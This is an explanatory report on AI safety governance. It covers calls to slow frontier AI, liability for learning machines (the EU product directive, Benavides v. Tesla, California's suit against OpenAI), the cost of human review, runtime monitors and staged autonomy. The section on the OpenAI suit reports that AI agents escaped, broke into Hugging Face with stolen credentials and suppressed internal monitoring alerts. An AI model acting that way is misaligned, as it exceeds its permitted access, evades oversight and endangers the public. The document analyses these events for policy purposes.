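Donald Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. If each government expects the other to race, each has a reason to race too. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China.

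Others think the danger is exaggerated because research has bottlenecks that AI can't yet remove. The weak results on open-ended research support this view. METR, however, saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, and METR concedes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

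The slowdowns so far show that slowing a company is harder than slowing one model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted Astra further because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the affected training fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. Limiting one model can still be useful if that model is the dangerous one, but limiting the overall pace would require a limit on total computing power.

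In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal speed limit on self-improvement that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for all companies, and that Anthropic will start with 14. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

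Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that dangerous AI is six model generations away once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half. The true delay would be shorter because the previous model can keep doing research during each wait.

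In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international deal. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

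The bottleneck argument is weaker as an objection to a waiting period than to a pause. Keeping a new model out of research for 60 days slows research only slightly if the model adds little to it, and if the model adds a lot, reviewers need the time.

Fourteen days and 90 days are both guesses about how long a review takes. A law could instead require companies to wait until outside evaluators have finished a fixed set of tests, using software that the new model has not written or changed. The wait would then lengthen as models became harder to check, although companies would have a strong reason to lobby for easy tests.

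## Allocating liability when control is shared

Tests and waiting periods can prevent some accidents but not all, and somebody has to pay for the rest. The pallet robot's maker wrote the software that learned to drive faster. The warehouse manager raised the speed cap, and the supervisor was looking at a frozen camera image when the robot hit the worker. Each of them controlled part of what happened, and each can blame the other two.

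### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they controlled it and could have predicted its behaviour. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do once it has learned from new experience, so Matthias thought it unfair to blame either of them. He thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

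The size of the gap depends on how precisely a maker must be able to predict a harm to be blamed for it. Any engineer could have known that software designed to deliver pallets faster might one day drive too fast, even though nobody at the robot's maker could have known that it would injure someone at that corner in May. Being able to foresee the general risk seems enough for blame, just as someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is to blame without knowing which child will find it. On this view, the gap covers only harms of a kind that nobody could have anticipated.

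People often find somebody to blame anyway. That person may be a "liability sponge", like the shift supervisor who signs for the robot but cannot change its speeds. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame and so protects the automated system and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

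In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software drove, and relied on a safety driver to step in. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. Vasquez was partly at fault because she had been looking away from the road, but Uber had given her a kind of monitoring task that people do badly.

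A rule that requires a human in the loop can make this worse, because after every accident there will be a person on record who approved the action or failed to stop it, whether or not she could have done better. A company that can pass the blame to her also has less reason to pay for a system she could actually control. One remedy would be to require the company to show that its overseer had a realistic chance of preventing the harm before it can use her failure as a defence. The obvious evidence would be records of how quickly she responded and whether she caught errors planted to test her.

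### Five ways to allocate the cost

| Rule | Who pays | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's fault | Whoever used the system carelessly | Careful use | The maker can leave dangers for users to manage |
| Producer's strict liability | The maker of a defective product, however careful it was | Safer design | Users have less reason to take care |
| Liability follows control | Whoever controlled the decision that caused the harm | Care by the person best placed to take it | Expensive disputes about who had control |
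| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, which may recover the money from someone else | Quick payment | A flat premium does not reward safety |
| Electronic personhood | The robot, from a fund in its name | Very little | The people behind the robot can cap their losses |

Suppose the robot has a 2% chance per year of causing an injury that costs €200,000, so the expected cost is €4,000 a year. The maker could prevent the injury with a speed governor at €500 a year, while the warehouse would have to post a guard at the corner for €30,000. If the warehouse has to pay for injuries, it saves money by budgeting €4,000 and doing without the guard. If the maker has to pay, it fits the governor. The warehouse could insist on a governor when it buys the robot, but few buyers know a robot's injury rate.

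Now suppose the danger comes from a stack of crates that hides the corner. The warehouse can move the crates for almost nothing, and the maker doesn't know they are there. Assigning liability to whoever controls the danger gives the right incentive in both cases, but only if someone can establish afterwards which case occurred.

In its 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider electronic personhood, a legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in a 2018 open letter, partly because the idea would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The critics were right about incentives, because a robot has only the money people put into a fund for it.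 A manufacturer could put in €50,000 and leave an injured worker to bear any loss above that.

The Parliament's 2020 resolution favoured strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the Commission proposed neither. Motor insurance shows that compulsory insurance can work if insurers are willing to sell cover, but if none will, the requirement is effectively a ban. Bauer notes that exclusions for generative AI took effect in the insurance market in January 2026.

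### The new European rules on defective products

The EU has mostly chosen to hold producers strictly liable. Its new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. The 1985 directive still applies to an older pallet robot.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The new directive makes three changes that matter for learning machines:

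- Software counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or separately. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.
- A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale.
- A maker normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A maker that can still send updates generally keeps control.

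The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This almost directly answers Matthias, at least on who should pay. An exception remains if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence would hardly help the robot's maker, because a brake test and simple measurements would have revealed the danger at the corner.

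The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not the unfair refusal of a loan. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which would have set rules on disclosing evidence and presuming causation. It dropped the proposal in February 2025, and Bauer finds no successor in preparation. A rejected loan applicant therefore depends largely on national law and rules against discrimination.

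### How logs shift the burden of proof

The injured worker probably cannot show how the robot's speeds changed, because the maker has the data. Under the Product Liability Directive, if the worker presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, while protecting trade secrets. If the maker fails to do so, the court presumes that the robot was defective unless the maker proves it wasn't.

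The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Under the preamble, this covers products that lack the logging equipment the law requires. If the technology is so complex that the worker still has excessive difficulty proving the case after disclosure, the worker need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

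Keeping poor records is therefore a risk for the maker, but deleting them on schedule may not be, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence the maker still has. The worker has three years to sue, while the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, so a maker sued after two years may no longer have them. The presumption for complex cases could still help the worker, but it requires some evidence that a defect is likely, which the logs might have supplied. A lawyer for an injured worker should ask the maker in writing, within days of the accident, to preserve the records.

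### California and Great Britain

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability. Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that someone else was at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The argument about foreseeability is often more serious than the one the law bars.

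Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns liability according to who is in control. Each authorised self-driving system must have a company that is responsible to the regulator for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car issues a valid request. For injuries, a 2018 act requires the insurer to pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

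The immunity protects drivers from becoming a moral crumple zone better than any general duty of oversight does, because it specifies when a driver's responsibility stops. The protection is weakest at the handover, where a user-in-charge who has ten seconds to take over before the immunity ends may again take the blame for a situation the car created. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

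### Benavides v. Tesla

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a fatal crash on the evening of 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

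McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He had at least 1,000 feet of clear view, or 11 seconds at his speed, and could have stopped if he had been watching, so he was not a pure case of a moral crumple zone.

But Tesla had also controlled a good deal. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, yet it neither sounded an alert nor braked. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with a visual alert that McGee would not have seen because he was looking at the floor. The manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use Autopilot on this two-lane county road. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times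 for inattention, which Tesla calls "strikeouts". He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use.

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the claims for defective design and failure to warn go to trial. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports her view that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

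In August the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla had to pay only its share of this:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) ≈ $42.6 million

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with both families. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, which is more than the roughly $43 million it would have owed without the punitive damages.

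A European court would divide the loss differently. Under the new directive, as under the old one, a maker's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party, such as a driver, also contributed to the damage. Tesla would owe the full compensation if its car was defective, and would have to recover McGee's share from him. European courts also award much less for pain and suffering and rarely award punitive damages, but the important difference is that the maker bears the risk that the driver cannot pay, which in Florida falls on the victims.

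In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented it. It added that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that making manufacturers pay for the harm those drivers cause would discourage new features. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot.

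Tesla is right that a maker shouldn't pay every time somebody misuses a safety feature. But it had a record of this driver's misuse, and it could have kept him off Autopilot after, say, his tenth strikeout without inconveniencing attentive drivers. That might not have prevented the crash, since he could still have sped and dropped his phone.

The crash records became an issue at the trial. Tesla had said that it did not have key data about the crash, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's Autopilot unit. He also found that Tesla had received a snapshot of the collision within moments, according to the excerpt in FlowingData (2025). Tesla points out that the judge found no bad faith and no prejudice to the plaintiffs, and calls the cover-up story false. One of the plaintiffs'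 experts nevertheless told reporters that she thought the missing data explained the punitive damages. If a European maker failed to disclose such data, the court would presume a defect without having to decide whether the maker acted in bad faith.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and in November was still asking it to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). If Tesla wins only its argument that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, it would still have to pay about $170 million.

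Other groups have joined the appeal to argue about incentives. The US Chamber of Commerce says the verdict could stifle innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are probably real, but we can't tell from a single verdict which is larger, and both groups have clients who stand to gain.

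### What California alleges against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, where no human operator was close enough to take the blame. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, which made it a public nuisance, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that he accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, and describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents.

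The suit depends heavily on foreseeability. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI has described its agents as able to take "dangerous actions that no human directed". If someone harmed by those agents sued, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from using that autonomy as a defence. It is less clear that AB 316 applies to this suit, because the law refers to harm to the plaintiff and the plaintiff is the state.

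OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That doesn't answer the claim about OpenAI's own testing, but it may matter to a judge deciding what a careful lab would have done. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. Bonta uses some of the company's disclosures against it, including a report in October that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other labs may conclude that publishing such findings is risky. A court could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a milder remedy.

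Florida's June suit over ChatGPT is broader. PPC Land (2026) reports that it includes claims of negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance.

### Whether unpredictability should excuse a developer

Foreseeability matters most in negligence, the ordinary American claim for carelessness. The injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and caused an injury that was not too remote from the breach. Courts consider foreseeability at all three stages, so a developer could argue at each one that its agent caused the harm in a way no one could have predicted.

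*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that courts should not accept this so easily, because opacity and unpredictability result from developers' choices, often to favour accuracy and efficiency over interpretability. It argues that courts should therefore relax the foreseeability requirement in favour of people injured by autonomous agents, above all at the duty stage, where clear general rules would replace detailed inquiries into the facts. Courts would still make those inquiries when deciding breach and remoteness, so that liability does not spread too far.

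In the pallet robot's case, a judge would rule at the outset that the maker owes a duty to anyone its robot might hit. The maker could still win by showing that it had tested the learning software carefully. This division seems sensible because it shifts the argument from the robot's behavior to the maker's conduct. The claim that opacity is a choice is less convincing for a person detector, since no readable model works as well. But choosing to sell the detector and let it work near people is enough to justify a duty.

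Other scholars start from agency law, which governs people who act for others. A business is normally bound by agreements its sales agent makes within his authority, so it might also be bound when its software sells a product at half price. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, advise against applying these rules directly to AI agents, because software doesn't respond to incentives and penalties as a person does. They instead use agency law to list harms that engineers should prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority or misleading third parties.

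They argue that much of the prevention can come from application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program uses another's services. For instance, a shop's API could refuse any order for more than fifty pizzas. They also find that developers' work on alignment lacks a counterpart to a human agent's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest. An AI travel agent that books the hotel that pays its developer most would break those duties even if it did exactly what the customer typed.

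This is good advice for ordinary commerce, but it helps less with agents that don't keep to the permitted channels. OpenAI's agents, for example, entered Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Preventing harm also doesn't settle who pays for the harm that still occurs.

### Penalties that keep oversight effective

When AI produces work and people check it, the client buying it can't easily tell whether the checkers are any good. Bauer models when a contract can solve this problem. In this contract, the provider promises to pay a fixed sum if the work fails, and a provider whose checkers catch few errors cannot afford to promise much.

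Suppose the work is worth €100,000, and the client can prove a failure 80% of the time. If the client checks the work with software built on the same AI model as the provider's, both may miss the same errors. Say this removes a quarter of the cases it could have proved, leaving 60%. To make the client whole on average, the promise must be at least:

€100,000 ÷ (0.8 × 0.75) ≈ €167,000

The promise works only if the provider has that much money or insurance and courts will enforce a payment of 1.67 times the actual loss. If they award only the actual loss, the client recovers €60,000 on average, and clients can no longer use the promise to tell good providers from bad ones.

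English courts can enforce a clause that sets damages above the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest and the sum is not out of all proportion to that interest. Bauer suggests that keeping capable human overseers could be such an interest. But courts will recognise it only if clients are really buying that capability, and clients can rely on the capability only if courts enforce the clauses, so the model has two stable outcomes. In Bauer's calibration for England, the market settles on large, credible promises if people expect courts to enforce more than about 1.77 times the loss. Otherwise, it falls back to damages equal to the actual loss.

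If insurers withdraw for long enough, the market can fall below this point, and it then stays there even after they return. According to Bauer, the United States and Austria are already in the lower outcome.

The model is ingenious but rests on thin evidence. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest, and chose the numbers from legal sources rather than estimating them from cases. Such clauses also protect the client who signed the contract, not a worker the system injures. The loss from the lower outcome may be small too, since Bauer finds it cannot exceed the cost of drafting contracts another way. For example, a client could agree to pay part of the fee only in months when the provider's overseers catch enough planted errors.

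## Deciding how much human control is worth its cost

A company has to pay for overseers who catch planted errors, and its machines stand idle while the overseers decide. The same money might buy the pallet robot better brakes. In some cases, having a person decide also adds to the harm. For each decision on its list, the company therefore needs to know whether a person prevents enough harm to justify the cost.

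### The case for less human control

Suppose a machine gets one decision in 1,000 wrong. A supervisor catches 60% of its mistakes but also overrules 1% of its good decisions. For every 1,000 decisions, an average of 0.4 of the machine's mistakes get through, and the supervisor adds about ten of her own. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she makes the results about ten times worse. Gaube and colleagues, who want better oversight rather than less, accept that overseers can introduce errors and biases.

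Waiting also has drawbacks. A software agent that needs one second for an action and waits thirty for approval does about a thirtieth of the work it could do without waiting. Where a machine is safer than the people it replaces, delaying its use also leads to more injuries. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, cited by Waymo, modelled the release of driverless cars under several assumptions. It found that, in its model, releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

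A company that pays reviewers must also compete with rivals that don't, and customers may never notice the difference in safety. AI developers say they face similar pressure over the pace of their research. This pressure is a good reason to want a rule that binds every company, but it hardly justifies having no rule, at least where a rival is cheaper because bystanders bear the harm.

### What the driverless-car data show

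By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Any injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
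| Any injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, reached a similar result with a different method. Driverless-car companies must report far smaller bumps than human drivers report to the police, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 977 incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Its rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this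 was based on two crashes. Waymo's cars have since driven far more in Austin, and its own data now show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

The main dispute is about which drivers to compare self-driving cars with. Both studies use everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a measure of how people actually drive, but accept that it is also legitimate to ask how well a person could drive. Comparing self-driving cars only with newer cars might also be fairer, but it changes the result very little. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found 90% fewer injury claims than for drivers of recent models, and 92% fewer than for drivers in general.

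Robotaxis are harder to compare with professional drivers. In July 2026 a report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans claimed that Waymo's cars had serious crashes at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire drivers, based on three Waymo crashes and 16 in New York. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the researchers have since retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. The current version, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, still recommends that companies have to make this comparison before they get a licence. That seems reasonable where robotaxis would mostly replace taxis, but the city would need sound data first.

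Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because nobody inside can get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers all US operators, reports injuries in 28% of comparable driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the share is 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That gap is in how often a crash hurts someone, so the result doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's advantage disappears.

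A rough correction using Teoh and colleagues' data shrinks the reduction in injury crashes from 81% to about 74%, assuming that crashes of empty Waymo cars would have hurt people as often as crashes of occupied ones. Waymo also points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%.

We can infer little from this about other companies. Most publish little or no mileage data, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that because reporting is inconsistent, there is no common standard for judging their safety claims.

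The data also compare Waymo's cars to human drivers, not to similar cars that nobody oversees. Waymo's cars have remote agents, and its staff can restrict where the whole fleet drives. The data strongly support removing the driver, but they don't show that the fleet would be as safe without the remote agents and staff.

### The case for keeping control

A system can perform well on average and still cause a rare disaster. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference in deaths between its cars and human drivers. Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles at the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data. A fleet that had three over that distance might be twice as safe, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance.

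Crash figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the US road safety regulator, the software sometimes prioritised getting out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus.

This fault was in thousands of cars at once, whereas a careless driver endangers people on one route. Shared software also let Waymo update every affected car within two weeks, which nobody could do with thousands of human drivers. But most of the violations came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In November 2026, the regulator began reviewing whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and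 has had no citations since March.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier relays a more basic objection, that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. The analogy is only partly right, because regulators do approve drugs that harm some patients if the drugs help more patients. But regulators also require consent, monitoring and a way to stop the trial. Pedestrians never consented to share the road with driverless cars, so monitoring and a way to stop the trial are more important.

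Control is also hard to regain once a company has given it up. If it dismisses its reviewers, it may need months to hire and train new ones, and the software may have taken on work that nobody remembers how to do by hand.

### Calculating what review is worth

Suppose a software agent carries out 10,000 actions a day and 0.1% of them, or ten, are harmful. Reviewers earn $40 an hour and spend 30 seconds on each action. They catch 60% of the harmful actions and wrongly block 1% of the good ones, at a cost of $20 each time. The daily cost is:

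- reviewers' time: 10,000 × 30 seconds = 83.3 hours, or $3,333
- wrong blocks: 9,990 × 1% × $20 = $1,998
- total: about $5,330

Review prevents six harms a day, so it pays only if the average harm costs more than $5,330 ÷ 6, or about $890. The answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change | Daily cost | Harms prevented a day | Review pays if a harm costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,330 | 6 | $890 |
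| Reviewers catch only 14% | $5,330 | 1.4 | $3,800 |
| Harmful actions are ten times rarer | $5,330 | 0.6 | $8,900 |
| Review only the riskiest 5% of actions, containing 80% of the harmful ones | $265 | 4.8 | $55 |

The last row is the most useful for a company that can tell which actions are risky. Reviewing the other 95% of actions would cost another $5,070 a day and prevent 1.2 more harms, or about $4,200 per harm prevented.

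Rare, very large harms can reverse the result. If 9,999 out of 10,000 harmful actions cost $200 each and the remaining one costs $50 million, the average cost is about $5,200, and reviewing everything is worth nearly six times its price.

The company would probably draw the opposite conclusion from its records. With ten harmful actions a day, the disaster happens about once every 1,000 days, so without review there is still a 69% chance that a year passes without one. A manager looking at such a year would see harms of $200 and conclude that review wastes more than $4,000 a day.

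Reviewers may also be worse at recognising a disaster they have never seen than a familiar mistake. With these numbers, review is still worthwhile if reviewers catch more than about 8% of the disasters.

Who bears the loss also matters. A company with only $5 million to lose would go bankrupt and leave its victims to bear the other $45 million. Its own average cost per harmful action is about $700, below $890, so it saves money by dropping review even though this leaves everyone else worse off. Compulsory insurance could correct this if the insurer charged more for unreviewed actions.

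The figure of one in 10,000 is the weak point here, because no company can measure it from the 3,650 harmful actions in a year. It is often easier to make the worst action impossible, for example by giving the agent an account that can't pay out more than $10,000 a day.

### Letting a simple controller take over

A spending limit and the pallet robot's speed governor are simple forms of runtime assurance, in which a small, thoroughly checked component supervises a complicated one while it runs. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* recommends such checks partly because tests before release rely on assumptions about the system's surroundings that may turn out to be false.

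The simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, goes further and replaces the whole controller when necessary:

1. Engineers build a simple backup controller and verify that it works.
2. They define the safe range, meaning every condition from which the backup can still prevent harm.
3. The learned controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks many times a second whether its next move could leave the safe range.
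4. If it could, the monitor hands control to the backup.
5. The learned controller gets control back only when the machine is well inside the safe range, so that the two don't keep swapping.

Suppose the pallet robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres a second and needs 1.4 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the backup must start braking 1.6 metres from the wall. Until then, the learned controller can drive without intervention.

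The best-known success comes from aviation, where the pilot is the controller that nobody can verify. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic system that predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the jet out of its dive. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. The system acts only at the last moment because pilots often fly low on purpose and would have switched it off if it kept interrupting them.

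Runtime assurance takes almost no effort per action, far less than review, but it requires someone to specify the safe range. For an F-16, that mostly means staying above the ground. No formula determines whether an email is harmful or a loan refusal is unfair. A company can limit how many emails an agent sends and to whom, but it still needs people or other software to judge what the emails say.

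The monitor also needs accurate information. The rule "stay stopped while the bus's red lights flash" is easy to write, and a simple check could enforce it over the driving software's other priorities, but the check would do nothing if the car failed to recognise the lights.

### Widening autonomy in stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing a driverless car with a safety driver, testing it without one, and deploying it to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. That October, after a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver but left its permit to test with one. The separate permits therefore let the state return Cruise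 to an earlier stage, although Cruise's robotaxi programme never recovered.

A company can also take back some of a system's autonomy. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road but drove into it anyway, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. A recall filing with NHTSA shows that on 20 April Waymo began restricting where its cars could drive in bad weather. Four days later its Safety Board decided on a formal recall of 3,791 vehicles (The Next Web, 2026). Waymo was right to restrict the cars before it had a final fix.

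The same approach would work for the pallet robot's speeds:

| Stage | What the robot may do | Evidence needed first | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose speeds for a person to approve | Tests in a simulator and an empty hall | A dangerous proposal that the reviewer missed |
| 2 | Set its own speeds up to 1 m/s where people walk | Three months without a dangerous proposal, except planted ones that the reviewer caught | A near miss, or a new warehouse layout |
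| 3 | Also set speeds up to 2 m/s in aisles closed to people | 30,000 corners without a near miss, and a brake test at 2 m/s | A person in a closed aisle, or weaker brakes |

The planted proposals matter because three months without a rejection could also mean that the reviewer approves everything. The maker's engineer should sign for the brake test, and the warehouse's safety manager should sign for each new stage. The operations manager shouldn't sign alone, because faster robots make her figures look better. Going back a stage should not require a signature.

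Each stage must also be large enough to produce evidence. New York let Waymo test eight cars with drivers at the wheel from August 2025, and Nessen reports no crashes. Human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo operates, so by the rule of three, the cars would need to drive roughly 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that they do better. Eight cars driving 100 miles a day each would take nearly three years to cover that distance, but the permit expired after about seven months.

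The warehouse should also practise returning to stage 1 for a day every few months, to check whether any of its staff still know how to judge a list of speeds.
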